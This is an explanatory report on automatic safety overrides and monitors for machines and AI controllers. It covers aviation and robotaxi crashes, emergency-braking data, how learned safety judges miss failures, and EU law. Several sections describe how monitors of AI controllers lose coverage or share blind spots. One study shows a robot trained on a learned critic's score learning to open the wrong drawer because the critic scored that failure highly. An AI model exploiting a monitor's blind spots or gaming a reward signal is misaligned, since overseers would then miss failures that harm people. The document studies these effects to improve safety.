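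Suppose a jet dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. Rolling upright takes one second. The pull-up then follows an arc with a radius of roughly

250² / (9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,590 metres,

where the 4 is the pull of 5 g minus the 1 g needed to counter gravity. The jet loses about another 210 metres before it levels out, so the recovery has to start about 340 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. If the system acted four seconds earlier, it would take over at 840 metres and interrupt many dives that the pilot was about to end anyway.

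The system waits to activate until it is necessary to prevent a collision, as Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, requires. Pilots who fly low on purpose would have little use for a system that kept pulling them away from their targets. The recovery works without any action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, Defence Blog reports.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014, probably because its count is older. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Both organisations helped develop the system, but the saves are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents because the override acts at the last moment, when the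 pilot has little time left to recover without it.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tend to push the plane's nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing wanted it to handle like the earlier models, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but the original MCAS used only one on each flight. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, which pushed the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel. Five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could push the nose down again.

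On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The error triggered MCAS, set off a false stall warning that shook the control column throughout the flight, and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. According to the 2019 accident report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

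A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. That crew, which had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Pilots could therefore cancel the override, but they had to work out that they needed to, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about three seconds. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

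After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines how to shut off the tail motor. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew shut off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

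Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. Limiting MCAS to a single activation addresses a problem like the one Simplex designers face when control passes back and forth.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In this case, the harm came from the designers' decision to hold back an override. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal accident report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

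| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the car classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The car plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | The car recognises a bicycle directly in its path, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
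| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it kept treating her as a new object and never predicted that she would walk into the car's lane. A learned judge that checked for unstable outputs might have detected the changing labels several seconds before the crash. The usefulness of such an alarm would depend on how often labels change on ordinary drives, which the investigators do not report.

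The car's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

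After the one-second delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. This rule did not account for the benefit of hitting someone at a lower speed. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began and about 3.5 metres away when it ended. If it had started braking at 7 metres per second squared 0.2 seconds into the delay, without the limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have hit her at just under 40 kilometres per hour instead of 63.

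Uber relied on the operator to take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and says an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blames Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes with supervising a reliable machine.

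The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's design turned both off whenever its software was driving. The companies considered Volvo's and Uber's systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's. Anyone who adds an override to an existing machine also has to settle which commands take priority.

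Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did not respond, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The warning alone might not have been enough, since the average driver needs slightly more than 2.5 seconds to start taking over.

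After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's systems switched on and changed its own software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even if a collision was unavoidable.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarises an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the taxi had correctly tracked both the woman and the other car before the collision.

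The Cruise robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian when it hit her. Most of her body was out of the laser sensor's view (Carrier Management, 2024). Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera the whole time, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

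The taxi's software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, for which its automatic response was to pull over rather than stay where it was. The taxi had already stopped after its left wheel ran over the woman. It then drove forward about 6 metres, dragging her underneath. Exponent also found that the software did not identify that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb.

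No one was in the taxi to cancel the manoeuvre. Cruise had remote staff, but Fortune (2024) reports that an exhaustive internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw that evening. The report quoted by IoT World Today concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

The woman survived with serious injuries. Within the month, California withdrew Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. Regulators alleged that the company had withheld important details from them.

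Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, because a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash or block the road, as Waymo's taxis did in the blackout. But whether pulling over was safe depended on correctly identifying what the taxi had hit. Staying still would have been safer for the woman whether the impact came from the side or the front. The designers could have made the taxi stay still until it had ruled out a person underneath, even though this would block some lanes.

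### Automatic emergency braking

Accident reports describe overrides that went badly wrong, and the Air Force counts the ones that succeeded, but neither source shows how often an override helps in everyday use. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car when a collision is imminent, is now standard on almost all new cars in the United States, so researchers can compare millions of vehicles.

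PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) is the work of a partnership between carmakers and the US government. It combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Cars with the braking system may differ from other cars in who drives them and how far, so the researchers compared crashes that the system should prevent with control crashes that it should not affect. In its basic form, the calculation is

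effectiveness = 1 − (relevant crashes / control crashes, with the system) / (relevant crashes / control crashes, without it).

If cars with the system had 50 relevant crashes for every 100 control crashes, and cars without it had 100, the effectiveness would be 50%. The researchers also adjusted for conditions such as weather and the driver's age.

| System | Type of crash | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injury |
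|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road | No significant reduction | No significant reduction |
| Lane warning and corrective steering | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |

For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" includes only those with at least a possible injury, because police reports often miss the others. The crash reduction from automatic braking for vehicles ahead rose from 44% in the oldest generation of cars to 53% in the newest. The figure for pedestrians may be much lower because they are hard to detect and can enter the road suddenly.

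The lane systems allow a rough comparison of warning and intervening. Warnings alone had no measurable benefit, while adding corrective steering reduced crashes slightly. However, the records list only factory-installed systems, and some drivers may have turned the warnings off. Every car with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so the braking figures can't separate the two effects, and some of the 49% may come from drivers who heard the warning and braked.

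The 49% also covers only crashes in which the equipped car hits the vehicle in front. If a car brakes for nothing and the vehicle behind hits it, that crash does not count against the system. Information about such cases comes mainly from complaints:

- In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was investigating about 3 million Hondas after 2,876 complaints of unexpected braking, with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related, according to Carrier Management (2024).
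- NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers another 295,125 Hondas, with three crashes and eight injuries.
- The truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks in 2026. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* explains that their software could revert to a default setting that placed the radar too far to the left, so the truck might brake for an object in the next lane.
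- An investigation into Freightliner and Western Star trucks, opened in 2023, began with hundreds of reports of false braking, including 24 crashes and one death.

"Phantom braking" can also come from systems other than emergency braking. NHTSA closed an investigation into nearly 695,000 Teslas in 2026 after reports of the cars slowing down under cruise control or driver-assistance software fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026).

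Complaints miss many events, but the crash numbers are low enough to allow a rough comparison. If one in 200 cars without the system hits the vehicle in front each year, a 49% reduction would prevent about 7,400 crashes a year among 3 million cars. Even if only one in ten crashes from false braking had reached the regulator, there would have been about 470 such crashes in the Hondas over several years. The benefit would be much less clear for a heavy truck, which may need a different braking response depending on its load.

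To keep false braking rare, the system has to be right almost every time. A car that drives 400 hours a year and checks for a collision ten times a second makes 14.4 million decisions a year. To brake falsely once in three years, it can make only one such mistake in about 43 million decisions. None of the learned judges in the laboratory studies has shown a false-alarm rate close to that, though most are designed to limit false alarms per run, not per decision.

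The US rule for new cars tests both kinds of error. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to warn the driver and then brake without the driver's help, in time to avoid touching a stopped car, at any test speed from 10 to 80 kilometres per hour. Other tests use moving cars, or adult and child dummies that stand in the road, walk along it or step out from between parked cars. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark.

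To test for false activations, the car is driven at 80 kilometres per hour over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and then between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 metres per second squared, to what the driver applies. The plate is used because radar is known to sometimes mistake flat metal for an obstacle. These two scenarios cannot show how often a car will brake falsely on real roads. A car that passes both could still react to the shadow of a bridge, as some truck drivers say their trucks do.

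With a few exceptions, such as towing, the rule also bars manufacturers from providing an off switch for the system and requires it to return to its normal setting each time the car starts.

NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking rule from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites the continued trouble 2025 models have avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. The agency also asks for data on false braking. A safety group quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Carmakers had already challenged the rule in court, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* quotes their trade association as saying the rule would "endlessly" frustrate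 drivers. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

### Why some overrides worked and others did not

| System | Quality of the signal | Harm from a false override | Time available | Could a person cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Good: the jet's motion and a terrain map | Usually an unwanted climb | Seconds at most | Yes |
| MCAS, original design | Poor: one sensor, with no cross-check | A dive, possibly near the ground | About 9 seconds per activation, with repeats | Yes, but only after identifying the problem |
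| Uber, braking held back | Early detection, but the wrong label and path | Hard braking in traffic | 5.6 seconds from detection, 1.2 from the verdict | The operator could take over, but got no useful alert |
| Cruise | Lost track of the woman on impact | Movement with a person underneath | Enough to stay stopped and check | Nobody on board, and the remote role is unclear |
| Automatic emergency braking | Good for vehicles, weaker for pedestrians | Usually a jolt, sometimes a crash from behind | A second or two | In many cars, by steering or accelerating |

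The Air Force's Auto GCAS and Uber's software both waited before acting, with opposite results. Auto GCAS keeps recalculating its recovery path, so it waits only as long as the recovery will still work. Uber's software waited one second however close the obstacle was. A learned judge that waits for a fixed number of high scores has the same weakness, because its delay doesn't shorten when there is less time to act.

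It also mattered whether the response made the machine safer. When Auto GCAS is wrong, it usually takes the jet away from the ground. MCAS pushed an airliner towards the ground, and Cruise's taxi drove on after it had already stopped. A weak signal may be good enough to trigger a response that leaves the machine safer even when triggered by mistake, but it was not good enough to trigger what MCAS and the Cruise taxi did.

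Being able to cancel an override helped only when people understood what the machine was doing. The crew who saved the Lion Air aircraft on its second-to-last flight had the same switches as the crew who died the next morning. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots found the right switches, but by then the override had helped create a situation in which switching it off was not enough.

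## What happens when the judge itself is wrong?

A judge makes a machine ten times safer if it catches 90% of the failures that the machine's own controller makes and each alarm leads to a rescue. If the judge and the controller tend to go wrong in the same situations, the judge adds much less safety than its test results suggest.

Engineers knew about this problem before anyone trained a judge. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) discusses the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software and is allowed to fail in at most one of every 1,000 emergencies. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

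Two complex systems that each fail once in 1,000 emergencies may fail together more often than once in a million. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and experiments with separately written programs have shown that independence can't be assumed. Some situations are harder than others, so if one program fails, the situation is probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too.

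### A checker that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is justified. The checker has to be so simple that it may contain no faults at all, in which case it would never fail however long it ran. Nobody can be certain of that, so an assessor estimates the probability p_B that the checker is imperfect. If the controller fails with probability p_A, then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

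A perfect checker never fails, so the controller and checker can both fail only if the checker is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect checker fails whenever the controller does. A hard situation makes the controller more likely to fail, but it doesn't add faults to the checker, whose design is fixed. The controller's failure is therefore independent of the checker's imperfection, so multiplying their probabilities gives an upper bound on the chance that both fail.

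An assessor may also worry about mistakes that affect both the controller and the checker, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for these. In their example, the controller fails once in 1,000 demands, the checker has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and shared mistakes have a probability of 1 in 100,000. The total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from shared mistakes.

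### Why a learned judge does not qualify

The catheter robot's judge missed only one of 206 failures in simulation, but that one miss shows the judge is imperfect, so p_B equals 1. The bound is then just p_A, the failure rate of the controller with no judge. The judge may still prevent many failures, but we can't tell how many from this bound.

Even a judge with no known misses would have trouble meeting the standard for critical software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers justify confidence in such software by understanding almost completely how it works, which they cannot do for a large neural network. Testing alone is too slow to replace that understanding. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again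 without failing. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours this way would take about 115,000 years.

If two components are reliable but not perfect, the probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance. The covariance measures how much the situations that tend to make one fail also tend to make the other fail, and engineers rarely know its value.

Suppose a controller fails once in 1,000 demands and a judge missed 10% of the failures in a large, varied test. Multiplying gives one undetected failure in 10,000 demands. But suppose also that the judge catches every failure its camera sees clearly and misses 80% of those that are partly hidden. One in eight of the test failures was partly hidden, which is where the average of 10% comes from. This controller rarely fails when the view is clear, so three quarters of its failures are partly hidden,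 and the judge misses 60% of them. The true rate is

1/1,000 × 0.6 = 6 in 10,000.

The judge now prevents 40% of failures instead of 90%, though the judge has not changed. The 10% miss rate was accurate, but it was measured on a different set of failures.

### When the controller improves

The share of failures that a judge misses can also rise as the controller gets better. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions during training. A separate safety monitor used a laser scanner to find obstacles and braked if a collision was near. The researchers ran each version on 2,400 trips without the monitor, then replayed each crash with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds.

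| Traffic and version of the controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Ordinary traffic, fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles, second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles, fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

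The fifth version was clearly a better driver than the second. But it had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. With the monitor in place, the fifth version crashed 18% more often than the second in heavier traffic. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage with the second version and reused the figure for the fifth would have underestimated the fifth's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

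This monitor was not learned and had its own sensor, so a judge can lose coverage even when it shares neither its method nor its sensor with the controller. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was immature and crashed far more than any real one. Their experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, found a similar effect with a learned judge. A simulated robot arm had to release a cube inside a tray, and a vision-language model classified each attempt as a success or failure from a final image. In each round of training, the researchers kept the runs that the simulator confirmed as successes and adjusted the controller to match them. They did not use the judge in training.

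The success rate rose from 66.8% without training to 97.0% with it. In some failures, the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor. The judge wrongly accepted 31.1% of these failures before training and 50.0% after. The tray's rim seems to be the reason, because it can hide the gap under the cube from a low camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 failures with the cube held below the rim and none of 160 with the cube above it. The original test set contained only cubes above the rim, so it did not reveal this problem.

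In this case, the robot still became safer overall. Failures of this kind that the judge accepted fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all runs because the failures became much rarer. About half of the rise from 31.1% to 50.0% also appeared when the researchers refitted the controller to all its runs, good and bad, so the size of the effect may depend on how this simple controller works.

Engineers therefore have to re-test a judge after each update to the controller, using failures of the new version. This gets harder as the controller improves. At one failure per 1,000 runs, collecting 100 failures takes about 100,000 runs. Deliberately provoking failures is quicker, but the provoked failures may again differ from the ones that occur in use.

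The test is also easy to skip. A judge that reads the controller's internal features needs refitting anyway when the controller changes, but one that monitors from outside can be applied to different controllers, according to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). The judges in both of these experiments monitored from outside, and they kept running with the improved controller but caught a smaller share of its failures.

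### Failures with a common cause

A judge cannot correct a sensor reading it cannot check. MCAS is the best-known example of an automatic system that relied on one faulty sensor, but the software that processes the readings can also be at fault. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because an algorithm mishandled false spikes in the angle-of-attack data. Airbus uses different designs within its flight control systems to guard against software faults, but this algorithm had no such backup.

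For a controller with a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby multiply the controller's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, then add the failure rate of everything the two share. Suppose the controller fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and a camera that both use fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours. The product is one failure in a million hours, but the camera adds ten more, so improving the monitor would make almost no difference.

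The judge and the system it checks can also share a picture of the surroundings built by other software. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car in which a safety check tests each planned movement against the car's map of nearby objects. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian won't be on the map, and the check will approve a path straight through them.

An Airbus A340 nearly ran out of usable fuel in 2005 even though it had an independent monitor. The computer controlling the fuel pumps could not send its commands, so the tanks feeding two engines ran dry while other tanks still held plenty. A separate device measured the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to suppress that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not classify both as failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition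 to prevent false alarms. Two of the four engines stopped before the crew landed in Amsterdam.

A controller and its judge can also fail together because they have the same designer. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), AI agents wrote programs to play a video game, some with built-in checks for failure. Developers then introduced changes that made the programs fail. On one group of 111 failures, the programs' own checks missed 59%, while a separate general monitor missed 3%. This evidence comes from a video game rather than a physical machine, but an engineer who overlooks a danger when designing a controller could easily overlook it again when designing the judge.

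Distribution shift can affect the controller and the judge together, since conditions that neither was trained on are likely to be hard for both. The catheter robot's judge, for example, became less reliable when it moved from simulation to a physical robot. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as happened in the Cruise crash. They add that engineers who collect such cases do not seem to run out of new ones.

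A judge's training can also have gaps that ordinary runs will reach. Ahmed and colleagues report that MIND caught 8 of 14 failures in a physical task with cups. It caught all six in which the robot failed on the second cup but none of the four in which it failed on the first, because the first-cup failures ended the run before it reached any state that MIND had learned. The small number of training runs does not explain the misses, since with equally few runs in simulation the typical AUROC was 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 on the robot.

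Fixed rules also go out of date. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes a safety rule that assumes a certain mass and braking force. When the machine became heavier or its brakes weaker, it began to collide despite the rule. Updating the two numbers stopped the collisions, but with weak brakes the rule then intervened more often.

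People can also deliberately craft inputs that mislead a learned judge.

### Training the controller on the judge's score

Developers may want to use a judge's score to train the controller as well as to monitor it. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the controller's mistakes, using scores from Robometer, which Bhardwaj and colleagues had also tried as a judge during operation. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer stood partly open. Before the training, it succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

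| Score used in training | Change in success rate | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record of the true outcome | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer, with the other objects put back | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

The last two changes in wrong-drawer failures are too small to distinguish from zero. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised these failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of runs, compared with 10.0% after training on the true outcome.

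Two common checks would not have revealed the problem, because the success rate rose and Robometer's scores separated successes from failures well overall (AUROC 0.85). Most failures made little progress and got low scores, but the scores barely separated wrong-drawer failures from successes (AUROC 0.54). Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces, so many low-scoring failures turned into successes and many others into wrong-drawer failures.

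This suggests a test that developers can run before training. They sort the untrained controller's runs by outcome and check whether any type of failure scores higher than the runs it could replace. The test predicted correctly in all nine studies where the researchers tried it. Their remedy, in the last row of the table, is to redraw the images so that every object the instruction doesn't mention is back in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward. The remedy needs no labelled examples, but someone has to be able to redraw the scene, which is much easier in a simulator.

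If Robometer then monitored the trained robot, it would encounter more of the failures it cannot recognise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends keeping monitoring methods different from training methods because a monitor is there to catch what training failed to remove. It also mentions a milder form of the problem, in which developers choose between versions of a model by how rarely each one triggers the monitor. They could pick the version whose faults are best hidden, although the paper expects this effect to be small.

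### Independent judges and simple guards

The obvious remedy is to give the judge different sensors, training data and methods from the controller. Guan and colleagues tried a second camera angle in experiments where the judge chose which runs to train on. In one task, having the judge also assess the second view raised the final success rate from 75.6% to 94.0%. In another, the second view raised it from 91.4% to 93.8%, while requiring a higher score instead lowered it to 72.8% because the judge then discarded too many good runs.

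Combining different signals can also help. FIPER normally raises an alarm only when both of its signals indicate a failure, but *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* suggests letting either signal trigger the alarm when a failure could endanger people.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that using different designs usually makes a system more reliable. But they object that nobody can show how much more reliable in a particular case, so multiplying two failure rates remains naive. They would instead put a simple, conventionally engineered guard behind the learned parts and base the safety argument on that guard.

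A guard with no learned components works best when the danger is easy to measure. A conventional navigation system, for instance, can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track. On an ordinary road, the nearest equivalent is radar-based emergency braking, but engineers can give strong assurance for it only in narrow conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, suggest "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph" as an example. A car could carry several guards for different conditions and switch between them, although choosing the right one may require a learned component.

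Simple guards may brake for no good reason, as ordinary cars sometimes do, or brake hard when slowing down earlier would have been enough. They also do nothing about many other kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend a learned safety system between the main controller and the guard. Suppose the main controller takes an object on the road for a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment, but the safety system could have moved the car into another lane long before. Nobody has to prove that the safety system is reliable, because its job is to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate.

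A monitor can also work as designed and still do harm if it checks the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. But the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a near-perfect monitor is of little use if the property it checks is a poor sign of the danger.

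### Letting a verified guard use learned outputs

Many simple guards are crude because they have little information about the scene. Safety standards generally prohibit them from using a neural network's outputs, since an error in the network could then disable the guard. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out when a guard can use such outputs without losing its guarantee.

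In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, a learned system drives the car and a conventional program looks for obstacles in the laser scans. Engineers have proved that this program detects any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is its distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the program. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program has no information about where the lanes are, so the car may also stop for something in the next lane.

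Synergistic Simplex gives the guard the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The guard still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away.

Whether a learned output is allowed depends on its relation to the function that the guard checks, which is obstacle detection:

- The guard may use an output if neither function feeds into the other, as with lane detection.
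- It may not use an output that feeds into obstacle detection, because one error could then mislead both the learned detector and the guard.
- Bansal and colleagues also exclude outputs that depend on obstacle detection, because these would create a loop that their proof does not cover.

With an allowed output, the original guarantee still holds, so the car stops safely if only obstacle detection fails. If lane detection fails too, neither design guarantees safety, and the new one is riskier. Suppose a lane error alone leads to an unsafe action half the time, an unguarded missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane error makes the new guard fail half the time. When both detectors fail, the probability of an unsafe action is 50% with the old guard, 72.5% with the new one and 95% with none. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because a car needs correct lane detection to drive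 safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes.

They tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and obstacle. They made the learned system miss each obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time when the learned system ran without a guard, and both guards stopped it every time. With an obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, but the car finished only one of its ten runs with the old guard, compared with seven with the new one.

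When the guard rejects a command, it can also send the AI the obstacle's location so that the AI can plan again. Retries do not increase errors here, as they do with a learned judge, because the proof assumes that the guard never approves an unsafe action. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way instead of stopping for good. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested sending information in both directions together.

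The proof assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. The rule about which outputs are allowed covers how information flows between functions, but not how often they fail together. In the simulated car, one neural network estimated both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera images and laser scans. Glare or heavy rain could spoil both estimates at once, in which case the new guard protects less than the old one.

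## What do law and safety standards require?

European law allows a learned judge to serve as a machine's safety function, although an independent organisation will usually have to assess it before sale. The law also requires nearly every machine to have an emergency stop that a person can operate, but neither that stop nor a warning light can replace other protection. Technical standards add reliability targets that current learned judges are far from meeting.

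### Which law covers which machine

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets its strictest design duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These systems include AI safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. They also include AI safety components in some infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply.

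The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because the necessary standards and authorities were not ready. It also moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

| Machine | Where its AI safety duties come from | Starting date |
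|---|---|---|
| Factory or warehouse robot | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with the AI Act's requirements added by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical robot, such as a marketed version of the catheter robot | AI Act, alongside medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Water or electricity supply | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Car or aircraft | Laws for each sector, which have to take the AI Act's requirements into account | Depends on the sector |

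According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows risks at work, the aim is to reorganise the duties for machinery rather than remove them. But the effect will depend on the details of the new requirements, which the Commission has yet to write.

### Oversight and robustness in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the person in charge must be able to:

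- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It neither requires a person to approve each command nor forbids automatic overrides. A validity judge may stop a robot arm within a tenth of a second, as long as a person can stop the arm too.

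The article sets no minimum warning time. A warning three seconds before a failure may be too late for effective oversight, given how long people often need to take over, but regulators would have to decide that case by case. The duty on automation bias covers only awareness, and some of Volvo's test drivers crashed even though researchers had told them about the system's limits.

It is less clear whose output the person must be able to override. If the judge is the high-risk system, its verdict is the output, and a literal reading of Article 14 would let a worker tell the robot to carry on after the judge had stopped it. The Machinery Regulation suggests the opposite, because it requires that protective devices not be easy to bypass. It normally allows a machine to run with such a device disabled only in a separate, lockable mode, in which dangerous parts move at reduced risk and only while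 someone holds down a control. The AI Act's words "as appropriate and proportionate" probably allow the same restriction. The US braking rule for cars is stricter and, with few exceptions, bars an off switch.

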